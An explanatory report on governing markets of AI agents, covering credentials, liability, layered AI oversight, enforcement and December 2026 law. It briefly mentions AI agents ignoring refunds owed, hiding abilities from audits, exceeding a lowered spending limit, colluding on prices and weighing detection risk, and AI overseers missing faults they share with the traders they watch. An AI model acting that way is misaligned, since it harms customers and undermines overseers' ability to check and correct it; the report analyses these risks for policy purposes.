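Equal budgets require another kind of credential, one that shows each account belongs to a different human being. Otherwise, if every account received 100 credits, someone who registered 50 agents under separate accounts would have 5,000. Tomašev and colleagues propose using "proof of personhood" to prevent this. BrightID checks a person's connections to people it has already verified, while Worldcoin scans the person's iris.

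Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly one person for every 88 agents. People can have good reasons to run several agents, but a dishonest seller can also use fake identities that praise each other to look popular.

A credential can be genuine even if the agent behaves badly. In the simulated vending business, Claude Opus 5 could have presented a true record of completed sales while it ignored customers who were owed refunds. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) points out that an agent with good ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. It proposes audits that try to make an agent fail and using the results to decide what the agent may do. Such audits would catch more than ratings do, but Reid and colleagues note that a test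 can't rule out an ability the agent has a reason to hide.

A credential can also be out of date. In one of Reid and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on computer hardware, realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller knows whose agent it dealt with, but the company didn't want the purchase. Asking the agent to check again before signing would solve this case, and a cooling-off period would give the company a chance to cancel.

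### Registration and liability

Identity matters to the law as well as to trading partners. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an invention. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and American companies must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. AI agents have no comparable system.

Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. Victims would then have someone to sue. But the law rarely holds people liable for harm they couldn't have foreseen or prevented, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee little of what it does. New liability rules would also affect which agents developers choose to build.

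The other way is to treat agents as legal persons, much as the law treats companies. Victims could then sue an agent in its own name, provided it had assets that a court could seize. If an agent had $10,000 and did $1 million of damage, its victims would recover at most 1% of their losses from it, and its owner could avoid paying the rest unless the law made the owner liable. Agents that own property could also become the accumulators of the earlier example, whose savings gradually outgrow people's. Registering a responsible human owner avoids that danger.

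Tomašev and colleagues also warn that many agents may together cause harm that none causes alone. They suggest treating such a group as a single accountable entity, like a corporation. Victims would then not have to identify the guilty agent, but a court would still have to decide which agents belonged to the group and where the compensation should come from.

Governments might also license agents for work in law or finance, as they license human professionals, or allow them to trade only on approved platforms. Somebody would have to decide how long an agent's mistakes stay on its record. Hadfield and Koh warn that a permanent record might exclude an agent for one accidental breach, and that long records can drive all the business to a few established agents. But if records are easy to erase, agents can cheat with few consequences.

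### Layers of oversight

Agents trade too fast for people to check every deal, so Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of oversight. AI overseers watch the market as it runs, enforce simple rules and flag anything suspicious. A second automated layer investigates those cases and can freeze a payment or an account, the way a circuit breaker halts trading on a stock market. Human experts handle only the most serious or unusual cases. All three layers need records that nobody can secretly alter.

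Suppose agents make 10 million trades a day. If the first layer flags one in a thousand and the second settles 99% of those, 100 cases a day reach people. If trading grows tenfold, 1,000 cases a day reach them. The market's operators then have to hire more experts, slow trading or leave more decisions to machines.

The arithmetic also depends on the first layer flagging the right trades, because human experts can't correct mistakes that never reach them. Overseers that run on the same model as the traders may miss the same things, as happened when Anthropic's shopkeeping agent got a chief executive based on the same model.

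The operator of a market can see patterns that no single participant can. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace that monitors all its sellers and suspends agents whose prices rise together. This could catch tacit collusion, though it might also suspend honest sellers whose costs have risen. On the open internet, nobody can watch all the agents or stop them.

### What exists so far

Payments and communication have advanced furthest because companies can profit from them without waiting for a new kind of market. The following account of the rest is based on Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report and the proposal itself.

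| Part of the system | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Services from Mastercard, Visa and Stripe | A boundary between agents' money and people's |
| Communication | Shared standards such as Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol | Agreement among suppliers on compatible versions |
| Identity | Technical standards for credentials | A widely trusted issuer and a reliable way to cancel credentials |
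| Reputation | Early registries, such as Project NANDA at MIT | A system that resists fake identities and excessive praise |
| Separate currencies and fair auctions | Local currencies for people, mathematical models and early auction software | Evidence from real markets of AI agents |
| Mission economies | Proposals | Use at scale |
| Oversight | Controls within companies and individual markets | A way to stop a failure that spreads across platforms |

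The missing issuer may be the easiest gap to fill. Websites once had a similar problem proving their identity, and Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, largely solved it. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could issue credentials to agents in the same way, but none has done so. Cancelling a credential is harder, because no central office knows everyone who might rely on it. Making credentials expire quickly helps, but it is awkward for agents that run for months.

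Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small, supervised trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery robots. There may still be time for this, since Reid and colleagues say companies rarely connect their agents on purpose. But agents have started building parts of the system themselves. The share of public tools for agents that show signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. In a long-running experiment called AI Village, agents have listed themselves in public directories and written their own conventions for contacting other agents. Such conventions will be harder to change once many agents rely on them.

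## Whether governments could enforce the rules

A tax on capital, a ban on price-fixing and a licence for AI agents all depend on a government that can catch and punish companies that break the rules. The government also has to be willing to do so, and it has to keep its rules in place when other countries offer companies looser ones.

### A company with nobody to arrest

In his Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander imagined a government that bans Uber. A programmer responds by writing a ride-sharing app that takes payment in bitcoin and keeps a little of each fare. The app uses this money to pay anyone who supplies computing power, and perhaps sends some to the programmer. The police could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running. Alexander thought the government could shut it down only by arresting every driver and passenger.

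The police probably wouldn't have to go that far. Suppose a driver makes $3 more per ride than he could in legal work, and the fine is $500. On average he loses money once the police catch more than one ride in 167, which officers could manage by ordering rides themselves. Software can make this harder, though. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Uber had used a program called Greyball to recognise officials who were trying to catch its drivers and show them cars that didn't exist.

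A company that only moves money or sells software has no drivers to fine. One example is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum network that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, and a Dutch court later sentenced one of its developers to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running. In 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't treat code that nobody can change as somebody's property, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the next year.

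Such programs still need people to run the network they operate on. The DAO, the leaderless fund that Alexander mentioned, lost about $50 million to a hacker in June 2016. Most of the people running its network, Ethereum, agreed to change the network's records and return the money.

### Fines that a company can't pay

Most AI-run companies would probably have owners and bank accounts, so a government could fine them. Suppose a company can gain $10 million by breaking a rule and has a 5% chance of being caught. If it cares only about money, it obeys when

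chance of detection × penalty > gain

With these numbers, the penalty has to exceed $200 million, counting everything the company loses when it is caught, such as profits it has to give back. The economist Gary Becker made this kind of calculation famous in 1968. If inspectors caught half of all offences, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough. AI agents may make offences easier to catch because they leave a record of every message and payment, but only if inspectors can get the records and trust them.

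Now suppose the company has only $2 million in assets. If it still has the $10 million gain when inspectors catch it, it can lose at most $12 million, so a 5% chance of being caught means an expected loss of at most $600,000. Inspectors would have to catch more than 83% of offences to deter it. If the owners have already paid themselves the $10 million, the company can lose only $2 million, so the offence pays even when detection is certain. Courts can sometimes recover such payments, but they have to find the owners first.

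Lawyers call a company like this judgment-proof. AI agents could make such companies more common, because an owner could split one business into a hundred small ones without hiring a hundred managers. Human managers also fear prison and disgrace, which may keep them honest when a fine is too small to deter them. It isn't clear what an AI agent would fear. In the vending trials, Claude Opus 4.8 did consider whether anyone would report it, so some agents may respond to the risk of detection.

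### Insurance, a responsible person and control of supplies

Governments could require companies to insure against the harm they might do. Suppose an AI-run delivery company with $2 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident. A safety system costing $100,000 a year would halve that risk. Without insurance, the company can lose only its $2 million, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year. Halving that saves $10,000, so the system isn't worth buying. Insurance for the full harm would cost at least $500,000 a year. If the insurer halves the premium for companies with the safety system, the company saves at least $250,000 a year by buying it.

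The United States already requires oil tanker operators to prove that they could pay for a spill. But insurers can only price risks they understand, and they can't cover a disaster large enough to bankrupt them. Anthropic has warned investors that an AI catastrophe might be uninsurable. Insurance is also meant for accidents, so it would do little about an agent that fixes prices on purpose.

A government could instead require each company to name a person who is responsible for what its agents do. Since 2016, large British banks have had to name senior managers responsible for each part of their business. Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be human, though it doesn't require this of the managers of a limited liability company. A company could evade such a rule by paying somebody just to sign the forms. Naming a person improves the company's conduct only if that person understands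 what the agents are doing and has the power to stop them.

Neither remedy works on a company with no owner, but such a company still needs computers, electricity and usually some way to pay people. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax and want cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to keep the records and enforce the rules for it. These companies already collect data on how much computing their customers use and for what type of work. A government could also order them to cut off an agent that breaks the law. This would work best against large operations, such as a network of automated factories, because data centres and power lines are hard to hide. It would work less well against Alexander's ride-sharing app, which might run on a few borrowed computers.

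Cutting off payments is quick, which also makes it easy to abuse. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, although no court had convicted it of anything. WikiLeaks later began accepting bitcoin, as Alexander's app would.

The European Union is already pressing intermediaries. Its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. That day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop "nudification" apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Questioning a few large companies is much easier than finding every app's maker.

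### The intelligence curse

A government with these powers might have little reason to use them for the public. Today, looking after people partly pays for itself. Suppose a child's schooling costs $100,000 and raises her lifetime taxes by $150,000. A government that cared only about revenue would still fund it. If machines did most of the work and schooling raised her taxes by only $5,000, the same government would save money by not funding it.

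A state that depends on taxes from a few AI companies has less reason to look after its citizens and more reason to keep the companies happy. Some writers on AI call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to be badly governed.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the economist Carvalho (2025), describes a similar danger. Throughout history, owners of capital have needed workers, and Carvalho thinks this mutual dependence helped to sustain democratic institutions. Without it, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. In this scenario, which Carvalho calls an unlikely worst case, AI companies also become strong enough to punish a country by denying it access to AI, much as workers can call a national strike. If a government threatened to cut off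 a company's electricity, the company might be able to shut down the government's tax office.

The need for votes gives elected governments another reason to look after people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that states could lose interest in citizens whose work they don't need, but he expects those with formal power over the state, including voters in a working democracy, to keep that power. He also suggests giving everyone an AI system that actively represents their political interests, which could help people notice when a government has stopped enforcing a rule.

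### What happened in oil states

The evidence that oil helps dictators is fairly strong. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. An analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy.

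The usual explanation is that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy off their opponents. An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia supports part of this. Villagers monitored public officials more closely when the researchers made them think of public money as coming from their taxes, but not when it came as a windfall. But Ross describes the statistical support for the explanation across countries as somewhat fragile.

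In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that earlier studies of the resource curse covered too few years and could be mistaking other differences between countries for the effects of oil. Using data back to 1800, they found no curse. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong sign of a curse before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took control of the industry, and after 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers.

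This history suggests the effect of AI profits would depend on who receives them. A dictator who owned half of his country's AI companies would resemble the ruler of an oil state after the 1970s. Leaving the profits with the companies would give him less money to buy support but make the companies more powerful. A fund that paid citizens directly would be safer than one that paid the treasury, as long as the ruler couldn't stop the payments.

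Oil's effect on countries that are already democracies is less clear. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, and others find no effect. But windfalls seem to help local politicians stay in office. In Brazil, when windfall payments to local governments rose by 10%, the corruption that auditors found rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

Norway is the most encouraging case. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil in 1969, and it has used the money well. Today's democracies would also receive their AI money after building their institutions. But Norway gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. It has never faced the situation the intelligence curse describes, in which a state can do without its people's work.

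Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to name Oman among the oil states whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare when they fear revolutionary movements, as Oman's did in the 1960s and 1970s.

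Oman's example isn't very reassuring, though. If rulers share wealth because they fear rebellion, AI systems that can spot rebels early and replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot would remove much of their reason to share it. Democracies face this risk too, because an elected government could use the same systems to avoid leaving office.

A government can tax an oil field heavily because the field can't move abroad. AI companies can move at least part of their business, which gives them more bargaining power. But they also compete with each other, and if competition pushes the price of AI towards its cost, customers get most of the benefit and a ruler has less profit to draw revenue from. This is one reason to take seriously Carvalho's view that competition policy is a critical tool.

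### When other countries offer looser rules

Even a government that wants to protect people may worry about losing companies to its neighbours. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario, version 1c of the production web, in which the countries that loosen their rules see output and exports boom and their citizens get more goods and services. These gains make loose rules popular, so voters may not resist them.

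Suppose two countries each gain 100 a year if both keep strict rules, and 80 if both have loose ones. If only one loosens its rules, it gains 130 and the other gets 60. In a single year, each country does better with loose rules whatever the other does. Over many years, a country that loosens its rules first gains an extra 30 in the first year, then loses 20 every year once the other follows. If each country values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, those future losses are worth 180 today, so both do better by keeping the strict rules. Petrol stations can keep prices high for the same reason, but here cooperation helps the public.

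Davidson similarly argues that only a few parties have to agree, because the United States and China lead in AI and there aren't many big AI companies. These parties deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a reason to keep their promises. Truthful AI systems could also warn leaders where competition was heading and help them negotiate. Davidson adds that gradual disempowerment, unlike a sudden AI takeover, would leave people time to see the problem and respond.

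This cooperation could break down if a country that breaks the agreement can get so far ahead in a year that the other can never catch up. It would then gain 130 every year and have nothing to fear from retaliation. Inspections therefore have to catch violations before they give either country a lasting lead.

More countries may also have to agree than Davidson suggests. Few countries can develop leading AI systems, but almost any country could host an automated company that uses them. Even a large group of countries can reach a deal. In 2021 more than 130 agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, though the United States later won an exemption for American companies from the main parts of it.

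Competition doesn't always lower standards. In discussing safety at AI companies, Critch cites research that mentions historical precedents for races to the top. Governments also have some leverage, because a place with many rich customers can impose rules on any company that wants to sell there, wherever the company is based. But this only works on companies that need those customers, and a production web that traded only with itself would not. Governments therefore have more power over AI companies now than they would if people's share of spending shrank.

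Davidson's argument also applies mainly to people who are already powerful. He doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would let competition take away their control. They might well agree on rules that protect them but do little for everyone else.

A wider agreement may be under discussion. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that officials in Brussels are looking towards a global AI deal after the American midterm elections (Uuk, 2026).

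### The law in December 2026

Current AI laws mostly regulate model developers and particular uses of AI. The EU AI Act, which goes furthest, requires developers of general-purpose models to document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

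| Measure | Whom it covers | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Model developers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force |
| EU bans on certain uses, such as harmful manipulation | Developers and users | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | Developers and business users | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Most begin in December 2027 |
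| New York's RAISE Act | The largest model developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six technology companies | None | Voluntary |

The European fines are large enough to matter to a big developer. A 3% fine on a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion. If the company had a 5% chance of being caught, that fine would deter violations worth up to €75 million. Losing access to European customers could cost it far more. Big developers can also pay their fines, so regulating them partly avoids the problem of judgment-proof companies. A thousand small companies may run their agents on the same model, and the Commission can investigate the model's developer much more easily than all thousand companies. Regulating developers works less well when people run open models on their own computers.

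So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers began. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

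Among the EU AI Act's rules, those for high-risk uses come closest to regulating companies run by AI agents. From 2 December 2027, they will cover AI systems that recruit and manage workers, assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They could therefore cover an agent that hired and managed baristas for a café in Stockholm, but only for that work. The high-risk uses don't include buying eggs, setting the price of coffee or deciding what to do with the profits.

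The EU postponed these rules in July, partly because technical standards were late. A high-risk system already in use when the rules take effect is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, though AI models improve so quickly that few would want to keep an old design for long.

New York's law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but its fines are small. A $3 million fine wouldn't deter a company that could gain $10 million from a violation, even if it was certain to be caught, although a public scandal might cost it more. The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but the companies that signed it can ignore it without breaking the law.

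None of the measures in the table regulates who owns AI companies or limits how much of the economy one of them can control. None requires a company run by AI agents to carry insurance or keep a human in charge. General company, tax and competition law still applies to such companies, but most of it is written for companies whose decisions are made by people. The Utah and Idaho laws against legal personhood for AI prevent an agent from owning property in its own name, but not from running a company that owns property.
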